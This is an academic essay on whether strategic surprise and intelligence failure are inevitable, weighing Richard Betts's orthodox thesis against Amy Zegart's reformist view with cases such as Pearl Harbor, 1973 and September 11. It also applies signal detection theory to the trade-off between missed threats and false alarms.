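# Is strategic surprise inevitable? The orthodox and reformist schools of intelligence failure

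## What strategic surprise is and what the two schools dispute

A strategic surprise is a major hostile act or change for which a state is unprepared because it did not expect the event itself or its time, place or form. The standard American examples are the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the al-Qaeda attacks of September 11, 2001. Scholars of intelligence (collecting and interpreting information about adversaries) have argued since the 1960s about why such surprises keep happening and how far governments can prevent them.

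By January 2000 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, who later helped hijack one of the planes on September 11, 2001, held a United States visa. It did not have him put on the State Department's watch list until August 23, 2001. *Spying Blind*, by the political scientist Amy Zegart (2007), traces the delay to defects in the agency that its managers and political masters could have corrected. Zegart belongs to the reformist school, which holds that many surprises come from defects that people can repair. Richard Betts of Columbia University, who leads the orthodox school, has argued since the 1970s that some strategic surprises will always occur whatever reforms a state adopts. On this view, lapses like the CIA's will recur in some form however governments arrange their agencies.

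### Surprise and warning

Arnold's *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* quotes Betts's definition of strategic surprise, in which the victim "does not appreciate whether, when, where, or how the adversary will strike". Because of the "or", a government that foresees a war and mistakes only the place has still suffered strategic surprise. This was roughly the American position in December 1941, when Washington expected war with Japan but not an air raid on Hawaii. Such a wide definition makes surprise hard to avoid, which somewhat favors the orthodox school before any evidence is considered.

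The wording also fits attacks better than other upheavals. Arnold notes that some scholars reserved the term for deliberate attacks and called the Iranian revolution of 1979 an "intelligence failure" instead, since the revolutionaries wanted to depose the Shah and were not particularly interested in surprising the Americans. He rejects this restriction because the collapse of the Soviet Union mattered as much to American strategy as September 11 did, and governments miss both kinds of event for much the same reasons. To keep the term from covering all unexpected news, he borrows a test from the strategist Michael Handel, who counted a surprise as major only if it considerably affects the real or expected division of power among states.

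Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, extend the idea further, to new technology. Their examples include the Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the Chinese AI model DeepSeek, which in 2025 upset an assumption in Washington that China could not produce competitive AI at scale. They count a surprise as strategic if it overturns core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and calls for a major response. They admit that the last condition leaves the label partly to policymakers' discretion. Taken strictly, that condition would let a government avoid strategic surprise by ignoring a rival's new weapon, so the effect on the victim seems a better test than the victim's reaction.

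Strategic warning is general notice that a threat exists or is growing, and tactical warning is notice of a particular coming event, specific enough to act on. According to the seminar notes *Surprise Attack and Strategic Warning*, strategic warning covers who, what and why, and gives a government time to plan and move resources, while tactical warning covers when, where and how.

The word "strategic" therefore has two meanings. It refers to the scale of the consequences in "strategic surprise" and to how general the warning is in "strategic warning", so a state can receive strategic warning and still suffer strategic surprise. In February 2001 George Tenet, then director of the CIA, testified in public that al-Qaeda was the most immediate and serious threat to the country. Arnold cites the scholar Daniel Byman's judgment that this was strategic warning of the clearest kind. The September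 11 attacks came seven months later. After them, Jack Davis asked in *Strategic Warning*, a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, what role analysis has left if surprise is inevitable. He set tactical warning aside to concentrate on strategic warning.

### Two senses of intelligence failure

Gomez (2025) argues in *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure* that decades of case studies have produced no agreed definition of "intelligence failure". The political scientist Robert Jervis (2010) draws the most useful distinction, between two senses of the phrase, in *Why Intelligence Fails*.

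In one sense, an intelligence failure is a mismatch between what the agencies estimated and what later information reveals. Jervis calls this the most important sense and the least interesting. It is important because policy depends on accurate estimates, but uninteresting because anyone can detect a mismatch by comparing the estimate with events. In the other sense, a failure means that the agencies fell short of what one can reasonably expect from good intelligence.

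Poor performance is much harder to establish. A critic has to judge analysts by the information they had, and separately from the people who collected it. The critic can judge the collectors by what they could have gathered with the agents and equipment of the day, or by what they could have gathered if somebody had made different decisions years before, such as recruiting sources in a country that later became important. The further back a critic looks, the more failures seem correctable.

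An estimate can be wrong without being careless. In 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis, American analysts judged that the Soviet Union would not place nuclear missiles in Cuba, but it did. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for the estimate, later explained that he and his colleagues "could not believe that Khrushchev could make such a mistake". There was clearly a mismatch between the estimate and what happened, but the analysis was not necessarily poor. The analysts had reasoned from what Khrushchev stood to lose, and he did have to remove the missiles. As Gomez points out, they had also advised the United States to keep watching the island in case they were wrong, and American intelligence then found the missiles. A critic can still object that they assumed Khrushchev saw risk the way they did.

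If an analyst correctly puts the chance of an event at one in ten and reports it as unlikely, the event may still happen. Over many such reports, about a tenth will turn out wrong without any mistake in reasoning. Jervis complains that postmortems usually take a wrong answer as proof that the procedure was bad.

In a policy failure, leaders have adequate warning but do not act well on it. A 1990 American intelligence estimate predicted that Yugoslavia would break up amid ethnic violence, but Gomez finds no apparent effect on policy, and officials seemed surprised when the fighting began. He objects to journalists' and politicians' habit of calling such episodes intelligence failures.

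In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the article that set out the orthodox position, Betts argued that intelligence failure is inseparable from policy failure, because analysis and decision affect each other and because authorities often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. How one classifies ignored warnings affects the dispute between the schools. If every ignored warning counts as an intelligence failure, no reform inside the agencies could eliminate intelligence failure, since the people who ignored the warnings work elsewhere. The agencies look much easier to fix if ignored warnings are counted separately.

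### From collection to decision

Information about a threat must pass through four stages before it is useful. Collectors gather it from intercepted messages, photographs or human sources. Analysts work out what it means. Someone passes their conclusions to the people who need them. Finally, a decision-maker has to believe the conclusions and act on them.

More money cannot remove every limit on intelligence collection. Jervis describes intelligence as a game between hiders and finders in which the hiders usually have the easier job, since intentions may exist in only a few heads and can change quickly. Sometimes there is no intention to find. On November 9, 1989, an East German official gave muddled answers about new border rules at a press conference. Within hours, crowds went to the crossing points and the guards began to let them through. Gomez asks how any agency could have predicted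 the fall of the Berlin Wall that day when the official did not know what his words would cause.

Analysts have to sort the relevant evidence from the rest. Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of Pearl Harbor, gave the field its terms for the two kinds. Signals are evidence that points to the coming event, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around them. Handel traced the noise to the enemy's deceptions and divisions, to an international scene either too busy or too quiet, and to the analysts' own assumptions. Such assumptions misled Israeli and American analysts in 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The analysts saw that the two countries were too weak to retake their lost territory by force, and concluded that they would not try. By Henry Kissinger's account, which Arnold relates, the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, instead wanted the war to shake the belief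 that Israel was invincible.

The visa case was mainly a failure of transmission, because what the CIA knew did not reach the departments that could have used it. Stalin is the classic example of failure at the decision stage. He had abundant warning of the German invasion of 1941 but believed he could avert it by avoiding any defensive measure that might look like a provocation (publisher's account of Betts 1982, *Surprise Attack*). He lacked receptivity, a decision-maker's readiness to believe a warning and act on it.

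*Analysis, War, and Decision*, which represents the orthodox school, argues that major failures come primarily from the psychology of leaders and much less from analysts who failed to detect the relevant data. According to Betts, collectors seldom make the crucial mistakes, analysts occasionally do, and the people who read the finished product make most of them. Zegart places the main trouble in the intelligence organizations themselves, in their cultures, their promotion incentives, and the structures that divide one agency from another. These defects can do harm at any stage from collection to decision, but they show most plainly in transmission. She summarizes the evidence on September 11 as showing that the right information did not reach the right places in time.

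Some cases don't fit neatly into one school. American forces in the Philippines learned of the attack on Pearl Harbor about nine hours before Japanese aircraft reached them, yet their planes were still on the ground, parked wingtip to wingtip, when the Japanese arrived. News of an actual attack was as credible a warning as the commanders could have had. Arnold attributes the disaster to the time a bureaucracy needs to change its operating procedures. On that account, the failure came at the response stage, where Betts would look, but its cause was of the kind Zegart studies.

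### The schools and their names

The literature begins with Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). According to Zegart, the Pentagon classified the book and blocked its publication for five years, although all its sources were unclassified. Wohlstetter concluded that people have to learn to live with uncertainty, and Betts developed this advice into a general argument. Handel developed a theory of surprise across his writings on intelligence failure. Jervis, who studied perception in international politics, examined the CIA's record on Iran and Iraq, at first under contract to the government. Ariel Levite's *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987) was the first sustained attack on the pessimism of Betts and his allies. Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compares successes with failures and examines what kind of warning leaders will act on.

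Neither side chose its own name. Levite called Betts and like-minded writers the orthodox school. In *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (1989), Betts called Levite and those who agreed with him revisionists, a name some writers still use for the reformists. Labels that opponents give each other tend to exaggerate their differences. Zegart, whom later surveys place among the revisionists, thanks Betts in her acknowledgments for comments on her drafts.

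The two schools concede a lot to each other. Betts does not oppose reform. The Federation of American Scientists (2007), in a notice of his book *Enemies of Intelligence*, reports his view that prudent reformers should seek incremental rather than radical changes, because improving one part of the system damages another. He also acknowledges the defects that reformists complain of. A CIA review of the same book lists institutional myopia, gaps in coverage and negligence in standard procedures among what he calls the "innocent enemies" of intelligence.

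Zegart writes that no system is failure-proof and quotes Betts's line that "even the best intelligence systems will have big failures". She also grants that no one will ever know whether the September 11 attacks could have been prevented. But she claims that the American agencies were "nowhere close to being the best", so a theory about the limits of the best systems excuses very little of what they did.

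Both schools accept that what Jervis calls mismatches will keep happening. They disagree about how much poor performance contributes to the worst of them, and about whether an organization can correct it for good. In *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, James Wirtz (2024) draws from Betts's work the paradox that accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. This paradox keeps the argument going, because anyone who starts from the accurate signals will want to find out what stopped them from getting through. The same argument continues in Israel, where *Strategic Surprise*, an article from the Tel Aviv research institute INSS, answers the historian Azar Gat with proposals for preventing surprise and rejects the view that it is almost inevitable. The dispute affects whether a state should put its effort into agencies that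 catch more of the signals or into defences that still hold when the agencies miss them.

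## Betts's argument that intelligence failures are inevitable

Richard Betts published *Analysis, War, and Decision* in 1978, after the Vietnam War and after a Senate investigation of the American intelligence agencies on whose staff he had served. The investigation had prompted reforms, and he wanted to explain why such reforms so often disappoint. His argument has five premises:

1. Evidence about an adversary is ambiguous.
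2. Judgment is ambivalent, because analysts who face ambiguous evidence hedge.
3. Reforms atrophy. The safeguards that a government adopts after one failure weaken before the next.
4. Leaders cause the worst failures more often than collectors or analysts do, because they discount what doesn't fit their beliefs.
5. Analysis and decision affect each other, so nobody can separate intelligence failure from policy failure.

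Betts concluded that organizational solutions to problems of analysis and communication cannot prevent strategic intelligence failures. The first three premises limit how good the agencies can become, and the claim about leaders means that even excellent agencies would not be enough. His definition of "intelligence failure" was broader than either of Jervis's two senses because it included ignored warnings. He generalized his premises from history, mainly from Pearl Harbor, Korea, Vietnam and the 1973 war in the Middle East, so each is open to counterexamples.

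### Ambiguous evidence and cautious analysts

Too much information can make evidence as ambiguous as too little. According to an essay on Betts's theory in E-International Relations, analysts who receive conflicting reports may oversimplify them, which hides the uncertainty from the people they advise. When the evidence is inconclusive, both analysts and leaders tend to rely on intuition.

A rule to trust finished analysis would have helped American officials in the Cyprus crisis of 1974 but done harm in October 1973. A Senate committee found that during the Cyprus crisis officials had paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. Betts noted in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that the 1973 failure was largely the reverse, since officials disregarded warning signs that contradicted the finished analysis.

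A reformer could answer that governments can buy better evidence. Betts came close to conceding this in *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007). According to Nicholas Dujmovic's CIA review of the book, Betts thought the main intelligence failure before September 11 was "insufficient collection of unambiguous information". But he added that an all-out collection effort loses focus and puts the collectors at risk. His example was the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship that North Korea captured in 1968. The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form than its wording suggests. Governments can resolve some ambiguity, but not all of it, if they spend the money and effort and accept these drawbacks.

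Ambiguous evidence makes analysts ambivalent. Leaders learn nothing new from a cautious assessment that commits to nothing, and they can pick out the parts that favor their policy. During the Vietnam War, the military agencies running operations tended to report progress, while the CIA was gloomier. The CIA had criticized the results of bombing since 1964, but it also produced some more hopeful papers, and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, brought one from June 1965 directly to the president's attention.

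Editors can forbid hedging, but an estimate may then sound too certain. A reviewer of *Enemies of Intelligence* in The American Interest, who had himself managed such estimates, observes that the managers of the October 2002 American estimate on Iraqi weapons succeeded in keeping out the "weasel words". As a result, the estimate sounded much too certain for the little evidence behind it. A better answer to Betts would be for analysts to state their confidence as a number, which would avoid both vagueness and false certainty. Leaders would find it harder to misread an estimate, but they would still have to decide what a one-in-five chance of war justifies, and they could still prefer the agency with the more convenient number.

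### Why reforms atrophy

Safeguards against surprise take time, effort and money every day, and the events they guard against are rare. Betts expected changes to erode quickly unless the people who use intelligence benefited from them in practice. He quoted the sociologist Harold Wilensky, who thought that time helps intelligence only where knowledge is the goal, as in science. In other organizations, Wilensky wrote, "time subverts intelligence", because maintaining authority and serving established doctrine eventually take priority.

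The process can be quick. In late 1999 the American government went on alert against terrorist attacks timed for the new millennium. E-International Relations reports that the September 11 Commission found the government did not repeat this government-wide effort less than two years later, in the summer of 2001, when warnings were again acute.

Reforms also disappear because a different failure discredits them. After the exposure of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, overseers urged new limits on who could see information about secret operations. A decade later, after September 11, the main recommendation was to share information more widely. Betts recalls this reversal in *Enemies of Intelligence*, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The reversal differs from atrophy because nobody had forgotten the first lesson when a conflicting lesson from the more recent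 disaster replaced it.

Some reforms do last, at least for a while, and Betts gives an example in his footnotes. The American armed services once penalized intelligence work in promotions, so competent officers avoided it. Betts called this a valid criticism and wrote that the services' own intelligence agencies had corrected the problem by the early 1970s, though the Defense Intelligence Agency had not. A change to promotion rules probably lasts longer than a call for vigilance, because it takes no special effort to maintain and the officers who benefit will defend it. This suggests that atrophy is a tendency whose strength depends on the kind of reform. The tendency still makes some failures likely, but it gives reformers a reason to choose changes that can outlast the memory of the disaster.

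### Leaders, and the border between intelligence and policy

Betts found three causes of intelligence failure. One is a mistake of perspective. People notice disasters but not the many attacks that intelligence helped prevent, so the record looks worse than it is. He considered faults in communication the most common cause, and they attract most of the reforms because investigators can easily identify them. He thought the most important cause was perception. Analysts and leaders interpret new reports in light of what they already believe, so a warning that contradicts those beliefs has to be much stronger to convince them.

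Leaders also have little time to read intelligence. Betts had worked briefly on the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, and he admitted that even as a junior member he "never had time to read all the intelligence analyses" relevant to his work. His seniors had less time and more to read. He later wrote in *Foreign Affairs* magazine that at the highest levels of government the typical problem is "less often the misuse of intelligence than the non-use".

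Betts claimed in 1978 that leaders' psychology was the primary cause of the major intelligence failures. The best evidence against this is in his own later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, which traced the two great American failures of the following generation, September 11 and the estimate on Iraqi weapons, largely to poor collection. He thought the Iraq estimate, though wrong, was the proper one to make from the evidence available. If he was right, better perception by leaders would not obviously have corrected it. He nevertheless repeated in the same book that failures happen "more often at the consuming than the producing end of intelligence". Two cases can't refute that claim about frequency, but they do weaken his stronger claim of 1978. Other writers still attribute September 11 to leaders, as Betts would have done in 1978. The essay in E-International Relations treats it as a failure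 of policy, since Presidents Clinton and Bush both knew that Osama bin Laden was a serious threat.

According to the fifth premise, leaders choose which questions to ask and which reports to believe, and analysts learn what their readers will listen to, so intelligence is not a one-way delivery of finished facts to a decision-maker. Stephen Marrin, whose work on September 11 the same essay discusses, adds that leaders analyze the situation themselves and often know the details as well as the analysts do. An agency's paper is one of several opinions a leader considers.

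Even if intelligence agencies and policymakers influence each other, their failures can be told apart. Doctors and patients also influence each other, but one can still find out whether a patient ignored a correct diagnosis. An investigator can similarly date the memoranda and see who read them. Betts made the distinction himself after September 11, writing that if a political system declines to pay for costly defenses despite ample but imperfect warning, the failure is "at least as much one of policy as ...". The premise is defensible if it means only that repairing the agencies alone leaves policymaking, the other half of the process, untouched.

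### Six remedies and their costs

Much of the 1978 article is about proposals for reform. Betts examined six and judged that each either was impractical, given how little time leaders have, or would create new problems while solving old ones.

In worst-case analysis, analysts assume the most dangerous explanation of what they see. This is a natural reaction to a missed attack. But if analysts treat every threat as serious, all threats look alike and leaders grow less sensitive to the real ones. Preparing for all of them is also expensive.

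The political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy, in which officials with opposing views argue in front of the leader. He required that no side have a great advantage in power, information or bargaining skill. Betts replied that nobody can equalize these by design. Even if somebody did, wrong arguments would gain as much strength as right ones, and a leader who is not an expert would have to decide between experts who disagree. Getting a hearing also does not guarantee that an adviser will persuade the leader. During the debates over Vietnam, George Ball, a senior State Department official, set out the case against escalation in a memorandum of October 1964, but the president rejected it. *The Atlantic* later printed the memorandum as "The Prophecy the President Rejected".

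A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view because it is his job. His colleagues know this, so they can dismiss him without considering whether he is right, and the habit may make them ignore a colleague who really does disagree. The exercise can also sometimes give weight to an idea that does not deserve it. Betts nevertheless later proposed something similar, which suggests that devil's advocacy may be worthwhile despite these problems. In *Enemies of Intelligence* he recommended that every major estimate include the views of a generalist known for "exceptional thinking", who would argue that the adversary might break with past behavior. Unlike an ordinary devil's advocate, this person would need the standing to be taken seriously. The American Interest's reviewer says the role needs a "seasoned generalist" whom the experts cannot dismiss. Dujmovic notes that the idea was not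 new, since Israel had used such a system.

Consolidation merges agencies or puts them under stronger central control, so that one office sees all the evidence. Betts expected rivalry to reappear inside the merged body and thought staff cuts would create new gaps. In 2005 a presidential commission on Iraqi weapons recommended more centers to bring analysis together. Betts objected that such centers reduce competition between analysts and become large bureaucracies that hoard information themselves.

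Betts's strongest evidence against reorganization came from Israel. After the 1973 war, Israelis considered six changes, including a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, more independence for civilian intelligence and a central unit to evaluate reports. Betts listed an American counterpart for each. The United States already had most of these arrangements before the war, but it had also failed to foresee it. The arrangements were therefore not sufficient, though they may have prevented other surprises.

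Sanctions and incentives are meant to make analysts more honest, able or independent. In *Enemies of Intelligence*, Betts, like Jervis, points out that sound reasoning can still produce wrong estimates. Analysts who feared punishment for wrong estimates would presumably hedge more. Independence can also make analysts less useful to policymakers, because those who keep their distance from policy may answer questions that nobody has asked, and Betts quotes Jervis's remark that it is easy "to keep intelligence pure when it is irrelevant".

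The last remedy, cognitive rehabilitation, would teach leaders to recognize their own biases. Betts thought it the least practical remedy, even though it addresses what he considered the main cause of failure. Few leaders have the time or inclination for such reflection, and, as he later put it, "cognition cannot be altered by legislation". In 1978 he thought the ideal would be a director of intelligence who was both a real analyst and a talented politician, able to explain to the president why the agencies disagreed and to argue for an unpopular view. This would also require a president willing to listen to the explanation, which no reform can guarantee.

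These drawbacks don't show that the remedies do more harm than good. Betts did not weigh them against the benefits, and a reform with side effects can still prevent more failures than it causes. He accepted this in principle. The American Interest's reviewer notes that when he approves of an initiative, it is usually as "more good than bad". His general rule in 2007 was that what "can be improved easily helps marginally", and that whatever would help more is hard to improve. The 1978 list supports this rule well, but it gives much less support to the idea that many small improvements, sustained for years, would achieve little.

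### Alarms that dull and warnings that cancel themselves

Betts and Michael Handel, whose study of the 1973 war he drew on, also thought that repeated false alarms weaken the response to a true one. In May 1973 the Israeli command thought an attack more likely than it did in October, when the attack came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May. Handel told Betts that Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers after that, and so failed to influence his colleagues when he was right.

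A correct warning can ruin its author's reputation in the same way. If analysts predict an attack and the government mobilizes, the enemy may call the attack off because it has lost the advantage of surprise. The prediction then turns out false even though it helped prevent the attack. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim's remark that "successes may be indistinguishable from failures". If an enemy had been about to strike in May 1973 and the mobilization had deterred it, Elazar would still have been trusted less in October, even though he had been right about the threat.

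This makes it hard for a government to learn from experience. A list of alarms without attacks will include both mistaken warnings and successful ones. The enemy's archives might show which were which, but they usually open decades later, if ever. People who always deny the danger also build up an excellent record. Betts repeats the story of a retired British Foreign Office researcher who had denied every prediction of war from 1903 to 1950 and boasted that he had been "only wrong twice".

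Handel described other paradoxes of this kind. The riskier an operation looks, the less its victim expects it, which makes it less risky for the attacker. This helps explain why American analysts doubted in 1962 that Khrushchev would send missiles to Cuba. Another paradox is that the better an agency's record, the less anyone questions its conclusions, so an agency with a long run of successes may do the most damage when it makes a mistake.

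Leaders could avoid some of these traps by acting on general warning before they are sure. In *The Key to Intelligence Success*, Wirtz tells officials to expect signs that an adversary is becoming more able to act, but seldom a prediction of a specific event. He writes that some officials prefer to wait and see, and that by the time the matter is clear, it is generally too late. His advice is sensible, but officials who follow it will respond to more threats that never materialize, and lose some credibility each time.

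### Planning to be surprised

Betts concluded in 1978 that marginal reforms may make error less likely, but that the remaining barriers "will make some incidence of failure inevitable". He argued that governments should improve what they can and, in his phrase, develop a tolerance for disaster.

His next works addressed how to handle the failures that remain. In "Surprise Despite Warning" (1980/81) he observed that most major wars since 1939 had begun with sudden attacks, and that the victims usually had substantial evidence beforehand. He complained that scholars concentrated on improving warning and neglected the harder problem of getting leaders to respond to it. He also treated surprise as a matter of degree, since a state that mobilizes two days too late is still much better off than one that has not mobilized at all.

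*Surprise Attack: Lessons for Defense Planning* (1982) applied this argument to military forces, especially those of NATO. If leaders are likely to hesitate even when warning is good, a defense that works only after prompt mobilization depends on the weakest part of the system. Planners should instead prepare forces that can survive a first attack and keep fighting. This is the most useful part of Betts's position, and it doesn't require all five premises, since a state that has merely not yet reformed its intelligence agencies also needs such forces.

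By 2007 Betts had extended the advice from defense to foreign policy in general. *Enemies of Intelligence* ends by calling for "some logical relation" between a government's pessimism about what it can know and its ambition to control events abroad. A government that often misjudges other countries should avoid policies that succeed only if its judgments are exactly right. After two more failures (an attempt to bomb an American airliner and a deadly attack on a CIA base in Afghanistan), Betts told Bernard Gwertzman in *Terrorism Risks and 'Timeless Problems'* that some of the trade-offs "will never be resolved" and that reducing one risk sometimes raises another.

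### Does the thesis excuse poor performance?

The reviewer in The American Interest, a friend of Betts since graduate school, calls him a fatalist and "the Eeyore of intelligence analysts", but adds that Betts is not easy to prove wrong. This is itself a reason to object to his argument. Every new failure seems to confirm it, and successes don't refute it because Betts never denied that they occur. On the Army War College's podcast War Room, he discussed the idea that thwarted attacks far outnumber successful ones and attract less attention. He may well be right, but nobody can count disasters that did not happen, and an agency with a poor record could use the same defense.

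Betts did not intend his argument to excuse intelligence failures. *Enemies of Intelligence* distinguishes the organizational "innocent enemies" from the "inherent enemies", which are the limits of human thought and of intelligence work itself. Only the inherent enemies are present no matter who does the work, and he writes that even these are "not immune to defeat". He expects intelligence officers to press unwelcome news on policymakers, "grabbing the lapels" if necessary. Many of his ideas went into a bill by Senators Russell Feingold and Chuck Hagel to set up an independent commission on foreign intelligence, according to Columbia University Press' *Richard Betts and Intelligence Reform* (2008).

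Steven Aftergood, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, objected that Betts's category of enemies includes anything that restrains intelligence, so the United States Constitution would count as an enemy. Dujmovic called this a misreading that ignores the boundaries between the categories. *Book Review* (2008), on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, agreed with Betts that people forget his lessons after every disaster, but found a little too much "on the one hand, on the other" in his analysis.

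The more serious difficulty is applying the distinction between innocent and inherent enemies. When an agency fails to pass on a name, the cause may be negligence, which a manager can correct, or the unavoidable conflict between sharing secrets and protecting them. Usually both contribute. Betts offers no measure of how much each contributed, so an official can blame almost any lapse on the unavoidable conflict. His argument gives good reason to expect that some failures will occur despite every reform, but an investigator can't use it to determine whether a particular failure was inevitable.

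## Three meanings of "inevitable", and the trade between missed threats and false alarms

A writer who calls intelligence failures inevitable may mean any of three things:

- Over a long enough run, some failure will occur.
- Nobody could have avoided this particular failure.
- No reform can lower the rate of failure.

Someone can accept the long-run claim and reject the other two. A long book almost always contains a misprint, but a proofreader could have caught any particular misprint, and a second proofreader would make misprints rarer.

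Readers could take the subtitle of *Analysis, War, and Decision*, "Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable", in any of these senses. Betts's premises support the long-run claim. He did not argue that every past disaster was unavoidable, and he conceded that marginal reforms make error less likely. He described many sources of error, but not all, as "unresolvable paradoxes and dilemmas rather than curable pathologies", which implies that governments can cure some. Zegart also accepts the long-run claim and takes no firm position on whether September 11 was avoidable, but she denies that the rate of failure is fixed. Jervis thinks particular failures may have been avoidable, although failure in general is not. He sees no reason to believe failures have become rarer, but he also says scholars can't estimate how often they happen, so this is weak evidence that reforms achieved nothing.

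The schools therefore disagree mainly about how far reform can lower the rate. Betts expects a small reduction and the reformists expect a large one.

Suppose, for illustration, that an intelligence agency faces 20 independent threats and catches each with probability 0.95. It has a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of catching them all, and so a 64% chance of missing at least one. If reform raises the probability to 0.99, the chance of at least one miss falls to 18%, and the expected number of misses falls from 1 to 0.2. Over 100 threats, even the reformed agency has a 63% chance of missing at least one. Betts is right that failure remains likely in the long run, but the reform still prevents four out of five misses on average.

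Real threats are not independent. One mistaken assumption can hide several of them, so misses tend to cluster. An enemy also looks for the moment when its victim is least alert. The conclusion still holds, although the numbers change.

### Thresholds and discrimination

An agency could avoid missing any threat by sounding the alarm every day, so missed threats alone are a poor measure of performance. Signal detection theory, which grew out of military work on radar, counts both missed threats and false alarms. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, proposes it as a way to score intelligence analysis.

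The hit rate is the share of real threats for which the agency raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of quiet periods in which it raises one. Evidence of a threat varies in strength, so analysts have to choose a threshold, the strength at which they will raise the alarm. The lower the threshold, the higher both rates are.

Discrimination is the ability to tell threats from non-threats, regardless of the threshold for raising an alarm. McClelland measures it as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. Someone who guesses raises alarms equally often in dangerous and quiet periods, so their d′ is zero.

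Suppose that 10 of 1,000 periods contain a real threat, and that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width in dangerous and quiet periods. The table compares four imaginary agencies under these assumptions.

| Agency | d′ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Threats missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.9 | 90% | 5% | 1 | about 50 | 15% |
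| Stricter threshold | 2.9 | 73% | 1% | about 3 | about 10 | 42% |
| Looser threshold | 2.9 | 99% | 27% | about 0 | about 270 | 4% |
| Better discrimination | 3.6 | 90% | 1% | 1 | about 10 | 48% |

Only about 15% of the agency's alarms at the starting point are true, even though the agency looks accurate, because quiet periods outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1 and so offer many more chances for false alarms. In a similar example from McClelland, a drug test has a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. If 2% of employees use drugs, only 28% of those who test positive are users.

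A stricter threshold makes alarms more credible, but the agency misses almost three threats instead of one. With a looser threshold, it catches nearly every threat but raises about 270 false alarms, and leaders would soon stop listening. The agency can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other only by getting better at telling real threats from false ones.

The share of correct answers is a misleading score when threats are rare. An agency that never raised an alarm would be right in 99% of these periods, while the agency at the starting point would be right in 95%. The Foreign Office researcher who denied every prediction of war scored well for the same reason, but his answer never changed with the evidence, so he showed no ability to distinguish real threats from false ones.

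Disasters tend to move the threshold. McClelland suggests that missing the September 11 attacks made American agencies more likely to raise the false alarm about Iraqi weapons. He gives a more direct example from the Persian Gulf, where an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the USS *Stark* in May 1987 and killed 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the plane without judging it hostile. In July 1988 another American ship there, the USS *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the first disaster probably made commanders more afraid of a miss than of a false alarm, although two incidents can't prove this. He also thinks different offices learned opposite lessons, with terrorism analysts learning that nobody forgives a miss and weapons analysts learning from Iraq to avoid overstatement.

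Many of the remedies that Betts criticized look weaker in these terms. Worst-case analysis lowers the threshold, and punishing analysts for false alarms would raise it. By contrast, a source inside the enemy's command improves discrimination, as does giving watch-list officials a name that the CIA already has. Betts's premise that evidence is ambiguous implies that discrimination has a limit. Zegart replies that American agencies were working far below theirs.

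### What a record of disasters leaves out

To measure how much a reform helps, a researcher would need the agency's hit rate and false-alarm rate before and after it, but historians mostly have records of disasters. Jervis calls the study of failures alone "searching on the dependent variable", or choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. If investigators find rivalry between agencies before every disaster, they still need to check whether it was just as common before the successes. *Why postmortems fail* (Jervis, 2022) argues that political pressure and psychological bias usually lead government inquiries to use flawed methods. The objection to studying failures alone applies to both schools, since Betts generalized mainly from failures and Zegart's main case is also a failure.

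Successes are harder to find, since a warning that deters an attack looks like a false alarm afterwards. Suppose the enemy called off all nine threats that the agency at the starting point caught. Historians would then find one attack, which came as a surprise, and almost 60 alarms with no attack after them. They would conclude that the agency had never given a correct warning, although it had caught nine threats out of ten.

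### Gat and Barnea on attacks that open wars

The historian Azar Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, claims that every twentieth-century attempt to open a war with a surprise attack succeeded. He lists 13 cases, from the Japanese attack on Russia in 1904 to the Iraqi invasion of Kuwait in 1990, including Pearl Harbor, the German invasion of the Soviet Union, and the Israeli attacks on Egypt in 1956 and 1967. He insists that he did not select the successes and that there were no other attempts.

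The record puzzles him because armies massing for a land attack are usually visible. His explanation is that the same troop movements also occur when no war follows. The Soviet Union presented its preparations to invade Czechoslovakia in 1968 as an exercise. In 1973 Israeli analysts thought Syria was massing troops because it feared an attack after Israel shot down 12 Syrian planes on September 13. In 1990 American analysts took the Iraqi buildup for a bluff to win a disputed oil field from Kuwait. This explains well why analysts struggle to tell real threats from false alarms, since each innocent explanation would have been correct on many other occasions.

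Gat considers two objections to his count. The first is that some attempts failed and left no trace. He answers that historians know the wars of the century too well to have missed them. The second is that an attacker who finds the victim alert can wait for a better moment. He replies that it is still "nothing less than mind-boggling" that every decision to go ahead led to success. This doesn't answer the second objection, because if attackers go ahead only when the victim seems unprepared, nearly all of them will achieve surprise, however many others an alert defender has discouraged. Gat's count therefore measures how well attackers judge their moment but can't show how many attacks were prevented by warning.

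He also argues that bias and closed minds can't explain the failures, because they varied from case to case while the result stayed the same. In INSS's *What explains the October 7 surprise?* (2025), he makes the same argument about forms of government, cultures and the role of the agencies. This counts against any theory that makes one particular defect necessary for surprise. But different defects may have been enough in different cases, and his list can't be used to test that because it includes no failed surprise attacks.

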